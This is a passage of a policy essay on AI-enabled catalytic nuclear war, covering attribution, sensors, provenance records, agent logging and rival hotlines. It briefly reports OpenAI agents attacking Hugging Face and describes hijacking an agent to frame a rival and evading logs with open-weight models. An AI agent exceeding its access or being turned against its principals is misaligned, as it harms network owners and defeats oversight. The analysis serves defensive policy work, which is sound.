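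An order not to launch on warning alone has much smaller drawbacks. The United States keeps 400 missiles in fixed silos that an enemy could target, so a president who believed a large attack was coming would feel pressure to launch them before they were lost. Official 2013 guidance directed planners to reduce the role of launching under attack but kept the option. Giving up that option could mean losing most of the silo missiles in a real attack, but they carry roughly a quarter of the country's deployed warheads, and submarines at sea carry many more.

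Such an order would protect against a hacked warning system or forged evidence of an attack, because the government would wait for actual explosions. It would not protect against the bomb on the naval base in the opening example, because that explosion was real.

### The American fail-safe reviews

Steven Andreasen, a former White House arms control official, uses "failsafe" to mean safeguards against the unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of nuclear weapons. Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, writes that a commission under the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick approved more than 50 such safeguards in 1992. The Pentagon has released only a redacted version of the commission's report.

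*Summary of the 1992 Final Report* (2026), by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, finds compelling evidence that the Pentagon carried out one major recommendation. By 1996 or 1997, the navy had put coded locks on the weapons aboard its missile submarines. The locks make it harder for a rogue crew, or anyone else without the code, to start a war with a country's own weapons.

The commission also studied devices that could destroy a missile after launch, which would let a government cancel its retaliation if it discovered its mistake within minutes. But an enemy who stole the signal could cancel it too, so the device might make retaliation less certain. Little public information exists on whether the Pentagon acted on this part of the report.

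In the defence act for 2022, Congress ordered a new review of the weapons, the command and communications networks, and the systems that detect and assess attacks. NTI's *Failsafe Factsheet* (2022) gives cyber technology as one reason for the review and includes false warnings of attack among the dangers it should address. A provocateur could try to start a catalytic war by breaking into a sensor network to produce such a warning.

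The reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress, according to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, but the government does not appear to have published their findings. Andreasen had expected the next president to be responsible for carrying out the recommendations. In March 2026, the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, told senators that he planned no new formal review of nuclear policy because the 2018 one was sufficient (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, 2026). Outsiders learned what had happened to the 1992 recommendations partly from the 1994 nuclear policy review, so without a new review they may find it harder to learn what became of the 2024 ones.

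Any nuclear power can conduct such a review without a treaty or foreign inspectors. NTI and its partners have held workshops on the subject with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. But a review only produces advice, and its list of weaknesses would be extremely valuable to a provocateur.

### Rules for deciding who did it

A government could require a minimum level of confidence in its evidence before it retaliates. In the earlier calculation, a victim with survivable forces should strike only if it is at least 95 percent sure. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American analysts, defines "almost certain" as a probability of 95 to 99 percent and requires analysts to consider alternative explanations. However, the directive governs what analysts write, and no nuclear power has published a level of confidence that its leaders must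 reach before retaliating.

Requiring a set level of confidence before retaliating helps only if the estimates are sound. The analyst who ignored the possibility of forgery was 99 percent sure of B's guilt, so a 95 percent rule would not have stopped her government. A standing duty to test whether a third party was responsible would address this weakness. Before any retaliation, a small team would have to build the best case that one was. In peacetime, the team would work out which of B's methods a forger could copy and which details only B would get right.

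The team should also ask how much a crisis really says about B. Suppose that in calm periods B is nine times as likely as a third party to carry out a certain attack, and that a crisis makes B five times as likely to attack as before. An analyst who stops there gets odds of 45 to 1, or 98 percent. But a crisis is also when a provocateur would choose to act. If it makes third parties three times as likely to attack, the odds are only 15 to 1, or 94 percent. With a 95 percent rule, this one correction would stop the retaliation. (The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

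Israeli military intelligence created a unit to argue against prevailing views after failing to foresee the attack by Egypt and Syria in 1973. Colleagues may come to regard such a unit's objections as a formality. A third-party test would have more influence if leaders had to receive its result in writing before approving a strike, though in an emergency they might ignore that requirement too.

### A second kind of sensor

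The American warning system uses satellites to detect the heat of a missile launch and radars to follow the missiles later in flight. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Ground radars could not yet check the report because they could not see over the horizon, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm. The radars later found no missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the satellites' error.

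How much a second sensor helps depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose a government estimates a 1 percent chance of an attack, and each sensor detects a real attack 90 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time.

| What the sensors report | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect missiles, radars have not reported yet | 48% |
| Satellites detect missiles, independent radars find nothing | 8% |
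| Satellites and independent radars both detect missiles | 99% |
| Both detect missiles, but through one computer that always gives the same answer for both | 48% |

In the last case, the second report adds nothing, yet officials who didn't know about the shared computer would think they could be 99 percent sure. A provocateur who broke into that computer would have a very effective way to start a war. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, the American nuclear command network has more than 200 components, and simple forms of AI are already used in areas including early-warning sensors. If the same AI model interpreted both the satellite and the radar data, it could make the same mistake twice.

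Johnson suggests in his Modern War Institute article that social media could provide an independent check on a government's assessment of a threat. Thousands of people posting ordinary videos from a supposedly destroyed city would be reassuring. But two of his scenarios begin with fake evidence online, so social media would be a poor check on anything residents could not see for themselves.

Sensors can confirm that an attack happened without identifying the attacker. All of A's instruments would indicate that a bomb had destroyed the naval base, but they might not show whose bomb it was.

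### Labels for AI-written intelligence

In September 2026, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to let inspectors general investigate the false report about the Chinese ship and another reported AI failure. They called for standards to ensure that no intelligence report sent out "contains AI-generated errors", especially if it could lead to an attack on a nuclear-armed country (Gulf News, *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*).

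No standard can guarantee that. A more practical rule would require a named person to check each important claim against its source. Reports could also carry a label disclosing specifically how AI was used. If AI helped with nearly every report, readers would soon ignore a general notice, but they might pay attention to a notice that a chatbot had inferred a ship's cargo from its manifest and nobody had checked. These measures would cause delays, which may be hard to accept for a military that adopted AI to work faster.

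The Pentagon has struggled to apply even its existing principles. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review of how the Pentagon oversees its use of AI. The office responsible had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI remained incomplete in April (Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026)). A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

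The GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems once they were in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon's responsible AI principles come from a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that a memo is not a binding instruction. A labelling rule issued as a memo could easily go unfollowed too.

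Congress could make such a rule binding. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) calls for safeguards in the annual defence act for fiscal year 2027. After the November elections, Reed, who signed the letter, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). As chair, he would have considerable influence over such legislation.

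### How a provenance record works

A provenance record is tamper-evident data about where a file came from and how it has changed. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organisations founded in 2021. In 2023, Leica began selling the first camera that creates these records.

When such a camera takes a photograph, it records statements about the image, such as the time and the camera model. It also computes a hash, a short string of characters that would be different if anyone altered the image. The camera combines the statements and the hash into a claim and signs it with a secret key. Anyone who receives the file can recompute the hash and use a public certificate to check the signature. If someone edits the image with compatible software, the program adds and signs a new claim that refers to the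 old one, so a viewer can follow the file's history.

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the picture is truthful. A forger could photograph a fake image on a high-quality screen and get a genuine signature for the photograph. Keys and cameras can also fail. In 2025, Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer found a way to make one of its cameras sign an image that another camera had taken.

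The record is easy to remove. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and many social media sites have discarded such data when users upload a file. The picture looks like any other without a record. Some systems add an invisible watermark or store a digital fingerprint of the image so that software can find a saved copy of the record. A determined forger can try to damage the watermark too.

How suspicious a missing record should be depends on what share of genuine files have one. If 5 percent of genuine videos carried a record and no forgeries did, a missing record would multiply the odds of forgery by only about 1.05. If 95 percent of genuine videos carried one, it would multiply those odds by 20. The standard therefore does not yet help much with an anonymous video on the internet. It could help much more inside an army whose drones sign everything they film, because an unsigned drone video would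 immediately look suspicious.

A government could also digitally sign all its leader's broadcasts in peacetime. If its president later had to deny an attack, foreign analysts could confirm that the video came from the usual office, though not that the president was telling the truth. This would make it harder to discredit the real denial by releasing a clumsy fake one.

### Identifying agents and keeping logs

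Alan Chan and colleagues examined three ways to keep track of AI agents in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024): identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier attached to an agent's messages could show the recipient that an AI system sent them, and which one. In later work, Chan and colleagues also discussed linking an agent to a person or company legally responsible for it. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in 2025, already signs its requests to websites so that the sites can recognise it.

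An agent that is breaking into a network has no reason to identify itself, so identifiers would help mainly if important services refused agents that had none, or gave them less access. Identifiers could also make framing easier. If C took control of B's agent and used it to attack A, the agent might present a valid identifier that pointed to B. The more A trusted identifiers, the more convincing this would be. Investigators should therefore use an identifier to decide whom to question first, and still ask who was controlling the agent.

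Investigators could answer that question from logs if the logs recorded what the agent had read and which instructions it had received. But OpenAI's standard policy for businesses that build on its models has been to keep most of their traffic for no more than 30 days. If a provocateur prepared an attack two months in advance, the record of the preparation might be gone by the time of the attack. Longer storage would help investigators, but it would also expose more of innocent customers' private information to thieves and governments.

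Investigators would need the logs within hours, and no general rule ensures this. A bill that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 29 September 2026 would make large AI suppliers report acute national security risks to the Pentagon within 72 hours. It would cover companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million that either spend heavily on AI research or use models from a company that does. The bill is only a proposal, as The Vanguard USA stresses in *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). Companies can also report only what they have noticed, and OpenAI was slow to notice its own agents' attack on Hugging Face.

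A provocateur that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can avoid company logs, leave off the identifier and remove any code that labels the model's images. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies that rent out computing power could help monitor agents that people run themselves. These companies may know who rented their chips, but they often can't see what the customer did with them, and they know nothing about chips the provocateur owns.

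Because of this gap, even a careful search can make B look more likely to be responsible when it is innocent. Suppose A's analysts put the odds at 9 to 1 that B, rather than a third party, was responsible for an attack. They believe that half of the possible third parties would have used a commercial AI service and left a record there, that the other half would have used open-weight models, and that B would have used its own tools. A's AI companies search their logs and find nothing. This rules out half of the possible third parties, so the odds that B was responsible rise to 18 to 1, and the probability rises from 90 percent to almost 95 percent.

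Logs and identifiers are more useful for tracing people who don't mind being identified or who never meant to attack anyone. These include an AI company whose test has gone wrong, as OpenAI's did.

### Does waiting invite attack?

A country that waits weeks before retaliating can still punish its attacker. The United States began bombing al-Qaeda and the Taliban in Afghanistan 26 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. This counters the main objection to patience, which is that if a country is known to investigate for weeks before it retaliates, a rival may attack and expect to escape punishment.

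An attacker should care much more about how likely and how harmful retaliation would be than about when it comes. Suppose that a rival would gain 30 units from an attack and lose 1,000 if the victim retaliated. If investigating first lowers the chance of retaliation from 90 percent to 80 percent, the rival's expected loss falls from 900 units to 800, which is still far more than the 30 it would gain.

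The objection is correct if the victim would lose its ability to retaliate while it waited. If the rival could use the delay to destroy most of the victim's forces, so that retaliation would do the rival only 20 units of damage, the expected punishment would be 16 and the rival would gain by attacking. The victim would have the same problem if its weapons survived but nobody was left who could order their use. A country with exposed forces should therefore protect them before it announces that it will wait.

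Requiring a high level of confidence can also delay retaliation permanently. If the rival hides so well that the victim has only a 2 percent chance of ever meeting its standard of proof, the expected punishment is 20 units, and the rival again gains by attacking. Publishing the exact standard would make this worse, because the rival could try to leave just enough doubt. The victim can reduce the problem by keeping the standard secret, setting no time limit on its investigation, and requiring less certainty for smaller responses. In the model of uncertain attribution by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, a defender deters attacks better if it can commit in advance to how it will respond, but it should not necessarily commit to retaliating more after every kind of evidence.

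A state can still defend itself while it waits to retaliate. A warship's crew can fire at an attacking boat without knowing who sent it. A government can close its ports, disconnect a hacked network and move its leaders to safety while investigators work. None of these steps requires attacking the rival's territory, although the rival may find some of them alarming.

Waiting is hardest for a weaker country that relies on the early use of nuclear weapons to stop an invasion, as Pakistan does. Before Indian tanks advanced, Pakistan could still check a telephone call or a video. Once the tanks were moving, it could lose territory, and possibly some of the weapons it meant to use, while it investigated the incident that had set off the fighting. By then, learning that a third party had started the war might not be enough to stop it.

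## Defences between rivals and against the provocateur

Two rivals can also protect themselves together without first identifying the provocateur. Schelling suggested in 1960 that after an accident, or "possible mischief by a third party", the United States and the Soviet Union should have some way to verify that neither was treating the event as more than an accident. If each side knew that the other was not preparing to attack, neither would have much reason to strike first.

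A message could do part of this. One government would tell the other that an incident had occurred, say that it did not consider the incident an attack, and ask the other to wait until the facts were clearer. Without the message, the second government would have to guess both what had happened and how its rival was interpreting it.

Schelling also wanted inspectors on standby. In a crisis, the host country would invite them to look at whatever might reassure its rival, such as bombers standing empty on an airfield, and report home what they saw. He thought governments might briefly accept surveillance that they would never agree to in normal times, if the other side did too. Christian Herter, the secretary of state, had suggested something similar that February. Schelling acknowledged that observers could do harm by helping the enemy target the weapons they saw, or by noticing that some were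 out of order.

If both sides have gone on high alert, each may be afraid to relax first. Schelling proposed a synchronised stand-down, on a schedule that each side had thought about beforehand and that they could negotiate quickly. Suppose each side has 100 bombers ready to take off. If one side grounds all of its bombers at once, the other briefly has an advantage of 100. If both sides ground ten an hour and let observers count them, a side that cheats gets ahead by only ten.

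Contact between the rivals could matter even after fighting had begun. Schelling expected a government that thought a war had started by mistake to care less about revenge and more about limiting the damage. To limit the damage, it would need weapons in reserve and a way to talk to the enemy.

### What Washington and Moscow agreed

Parts of this idea became law in 1971, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* in Washington on 30 September. The text published by the U.S. Department of State never mentions third parties, but several of its articles would apply to a provocation by one.

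Article 2 requires each side to notify the other immediately of any "unexplained incident" that may involve a nuclear explosion and could lead to nuclear war. The anonymous bomb on the naval base fits that description. Article 5 then requires both to avoid actions the other could misinterpret, and allows either to ask the other for information. Article 6 makes the hotline between the two capitals the main route for urgent messages.

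Article 3 covers unidentified objects detected by missile warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems or their communications. A provocateur who hacked a warning system might leave such signs. If Washington and Moscow both reported interference within the same hour, they would have good reason to suspect that a third party was provoking both sides.

The agreement allows each side to ask questions but does not oblige the other to answer, and it has no procedure for checking answers. It covers only nuclear weapons, missile launches and missile warning systems, so a sunken warship, a hacked power grid or a forged video would usually fall outside it. A second agreement, in 1973, committed the two governments to consult urgently if relations between other countries seemed likely to cause a nuclear war between the two. That would apply more easily to an open quarrel between smaller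 countries than to an attack by someone unknown.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow. The centres mostly exchange routine notifications under arms control treaties, but they can also send messages unrelated to any treaty. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, note that staff contact each other every two hours to test the line. They argue that the centres have proved their worth, but acknowledge that their contribution to reducing risk is hard to measure.

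### Why a denial is not enough

Suppose A uses the hotline to ask B whether it carried out an attack, and B says no. B would almost certainly say that whether it was innocent or guilty. In the earlier example, even an analyst who allowed for forged code was 97 percent sure of B's guilt during a crisis. If an innocent B would deny the attack with probability 0.99 and a guilty B with probability 0.95, the analyst is still 97 percent sure after hearing the denial.

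B needs to do something that would be much harder if it were guilty. Suppose it offers to open its records to A's investigators. An innocent B would do this with probability 0.8, since it might have other secrets to protect, and a guilty B with probability only 0.05. The odds of guilt were about 33 to 1, so they become

33 × (0.05 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 2

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of about 67 percent. (All these figures are invented.)

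| What B does | Probability if B is innocent | Probability if B is guilty | A's estimate that B is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies the attack | 0.99 | 0.95 | 97% |
| Opens its records | 0.8 | 0.05 | 67% |
| Refuses to open them | 0.2 | 0.95 | 99% |
| Opens them, though a guilty B could often fake them | 0.8 | 0.5 | 95% |

A victim with survivable forces should strike only above 95 percent, so it would now wait. A victim with exposed forces had a threshold of 56 percent, so it would still attack a rival that had just opened its records. Cooperation between rivals therefore works much better if each has already secured its own forces.

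The offer would also make an innocent rival look guiltier if it refused, as one innocent government in five would in this example. The two sides could reduce this danger by agreeing in peacetime on a short list of records that each would show. An innocent government would then be less likely to refuse out of concern for an unrelated secret.

The last row shows why A must be able to check that the records are genuine. If a guilty B could produce convincing fakes half the time, opening the records would leave A's estimate slightly above 95 percent, and even the patient victim might strike.

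Schelling's inspectors could also help A judge whether a second attack is coming. Finding B's bombers empty and its missile crews off duty would suggest that none is, though it would reveal little about who carried out the first. In the earlier calculation, a low risk of a second attack raised the exposed victim's threshold for striking from 56 percent to 93 percent.

### Records that a rival could show

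After a nuclear explosion, B could let A compare the debris with samples of B's own plutonium, but the samples might reveal how B makes its weapons. A neutral laboratory could do the comparison and report only whether the two matched. In the 1990s, American, Russian and international specialists worked on similar equipment for inspecting warhead material, which would measure a container's contents but show the inspector only whether it had passed. A mismatch would not fully clear B, which might have used plutonium from another stock.

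Submarines are harder because, although B could reveal where one had been last week once it had moved, A might learn something about its usual patrols. A government that depends on submarines to survive a first strike has a good reason to refuse to share this, even if it is innocent.

Computer logs are easier to share selectively. A hash can show whether someone has altered a log file, just as it can for a photograph. Suppose that each day B computes a separate hash of the records of each of its military AI agents and gives the hashes to A, which cannot learn from them what the agents are doing. If A later accuses one agent of an attack, B hands over that agent's records for the day, and A checks that they produce the hash it already holds. If B had rewritten the records after the attack, the hashes would not match.

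These logs could help B if a provocateur had taken control of one of its agents, because they might include the false instructions the agent had read. They would help less against a general accusation, because a guilty B could have launched the attack from a computer it had left out of the arrangement.

Sometimes exchanging very little information is enough to trace an attack. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the July 2026 attack to OpenAI's agents by comparing a few credentials and the name of a server. Two governments could similarly compare a list of suspicious addresses without giving each other access to their networks.

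Rivals would have to be willing to share evidence after an attack. President Trump said in September 2026 that he would rather not share AI with China, because "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*China, US agree to establish AI safety channel*, Associated Press in the Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). He was talking about technology, not evidence after an attack, but a competitor would also learn something about how an advanced agent was built from a detailed record of its work.

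### The American–Chinese incident channel

Trump made the remark the day after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, at which the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House called it a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". China's State Council used almost the same words in its announcement but kept "AI", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments also announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House gave no start date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out.

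The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who negotiated the plan, spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency". The Americans had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to The Tribune's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*. In early October Bessent was still describing his proposal on the assumption that Beijing would agree to it (The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*). On 10 November he said the two countries were establishing a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development.

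Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, while the United States had not yet published its own account, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. If a human must approve an attack, that person could call the other side before approving it.

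It is unclear whether the channel will cover acts by third parties. The best evidence that it might is an interview before the September summit, in which Bessent said the two sides wanted to agree on the leading dangers, "whether it's uncontrollable agents, whether it's non-state actors, and cyber non-state actors" (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*). The two sides had yet to discuss the protocols he was describing. EconoTimes describes a narrower channel, for serious incidents involving each country's own models. A terrorist group's attack with a Chinese open-weight model might qualify, but the victim would have to know which model the group had used. Bessent's list also leaves out third countries, which were the main suspects in the Cold War idea of catalytic war.

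A system of warnings is also less useful in a catalytic provocation, because neither rival is responsible and so neither has anything to report. It works well when the side responsible for an incident knows about it, as when an American company discovers that its agents have entered a Chinese network. After a catalytic provocation, the victim needs a way to ask whether its rival was responsible, and some assurance that it will get a prompt answer it can check. The 1971 agreement at least includes a right to ask.

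The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* focus on other cases. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources without permission. He says each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for passing reports on. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. A staged attack could look like either, so officials who had to choose a category before using the channel might choose the wrong one.

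### When channels fail

Governments tend to cut contact when they are angry, which is when a provocateur would act. China suspended regular talks on military safety at sea after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. The talks resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, but Beijing refused.

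Rivals sometimes talk in a crisis. Washington and Moscow used their hotline during the Yom Kippur War of 1973 (encyclopedia entry *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*). They had installed it a decade earlier and were used to it. The title of an article by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, makes the case for building similar familiarity with the new channel. The Chinese and American militaries have had some recent practice, with a meeting on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 and talks on safety at sea in Shanghai later that month (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)).

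A guilty rival can also use a channel to lie. In 1962, Moscow used Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer whom the Kennedys trusted, to assure them that it was sending Cuba only defensive weapons. Bolshakov may not have known about the missiles. If A believes that B once used a channel to buy time, A will be even less likely to believe B's next denial, even if it is true. B therefore has another reason to back each assurance with something A can check.

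Finally, the provocateur may get into the channel itself. The hoax caller who alarmed Pakistan's president in 2008 was helped by Pakistani records showing a genuine Indian number. The Washington–Moscow hotline carries written messages, so a fake voice would not work on it, but a forger with the right codes could still send text. Operators can guard against this by confirming an alarming message over a second line that shares no equipment with the first.

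Blocking a channel may be easier than forging a message on it. A might take B's silence as a sign that B was about to attack. A test every two hours would reveal a broken line, but two hours is a long time for a government that fears losing its missiles in minutes. The rivals could agree in advance that neither would treat silence as hostile until it had tried another route, such as an embassy.

### Punishing the provocateur

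All these measures make a provocation less likely to work. Rivals can also try to make it more dangerous for the provocateur by promising that both will punish any third party they discover trying to make them fight.

For the ambitious country in the earlier example, an attempt was worthwhile only if the chance of discovery was below 2 percent. If joint punishment doubled the harm to the country, the limit would fall to 1 percent. Doubling the chance of discovery would discourage the country just as much, and two governments might well achieve that by sharing their evidence.

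The threat of punishment is less likely to deter a country about to be conquered, because a second hostile superpower could not take much more from it. It is even less likely to deter a prisoner sentenced to death or a sect that welcomes the end of the world. The threat will not stop such people from trying to provoke a war, but the rivals can still make their attempts fail.

Generous and colleagues observe that deterrence works only on attackers who think they might get caught. They warn that AI could lead to weapons whose origin is very hard to trace, such as sophisticated cyberattacks and slow-acting biological weapons. Even a severe joint threat would do little to deter a provocateur confident of staying hidden.

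Joint punishment is also difficult to carry out. The provocateur, C, may be an ally of one of the rivals, B, which would then have to help attack its own ally. If B protected C, A might conclude that B had ordered the provocation. A public promise of joint punishment could also invite a new kind of false flag, in which a fourth country, D, attacks both rivals and leaves evidence pointing to C, hoping that the two great powers will destroy C. The rivals should therefore require as much proof against a third party as they would against each other.

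### Paying for information

Many plots fail because somebody talks, and a reward can make people more likely to talk. The US State Department offers up to $10 million for information about foreign government hackers who attack critical infrastructure. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten people know about a provocation and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is then about 40 percent. If money, immunity and a safe place to live raise each person's chance to 15 percent, the chance of at least one report rises to about 80 percent.

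A person who works alone with AI agents has no accomplices to turn him in, so rewards would have to go to outsiders who notice something odd, such as an employee of a company that rents out computing power or a criminal who sold him stolen passwords. Rewards also attract false stories, and a provocateur could collect one by sending a fake informant to A with evidence against B. Investigators would therefore have to check a tip as carefully as an intercepted message.

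Companies whose agents cause an incident by accident also need a reason to come forward. Bessent says that AI laboratories must take responsibility for what their agents do, and he has rejected the companies' requests for legal immunity (Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*). Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but also a reason to keep quiet after something has gone wrong. Because a quick admission might matter much more than a fine in a crisis between nuclear powers, a government could reduce the penalty for a company that reports an incident within hours and increase it for one that hides the incident.

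### Limiting access to capable agents

A provocateur without access to a capable AI agent needs more people, skill and time. AI companies can check who their customers are and refuse suspicious requests. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent said the US and China would set up a protocol to keep non-state "bad actors" away from the most powerful models (AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*).

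Generous and colleagues doubt that such limits can hold. They describe the safeguards on models as notoriously brittle, and add that open models are not far behind commercial ones and that the United States cannot control what other countries release. China's participation would help with the last problem, since Chinese companies make several of the strongest open-weight models. Bessent told Axios that he thought the Chinese "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", according to The News International. But an agreement could not affect models that people have already downloaded.

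Limits on closed models may therefore delay a provocateur only for the few months that open-weight models need to catch up. Defenders can use those months to repair the weaknesses that the newest models find. When Mythos Preview exposed serious flaws in widely used software, the US Treasury worked with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they fixed theirs, and planned to do the same with smaller banks. Operators of warning systems, satellites and military networks in both rival countries would have to make their repairs in the same few months.
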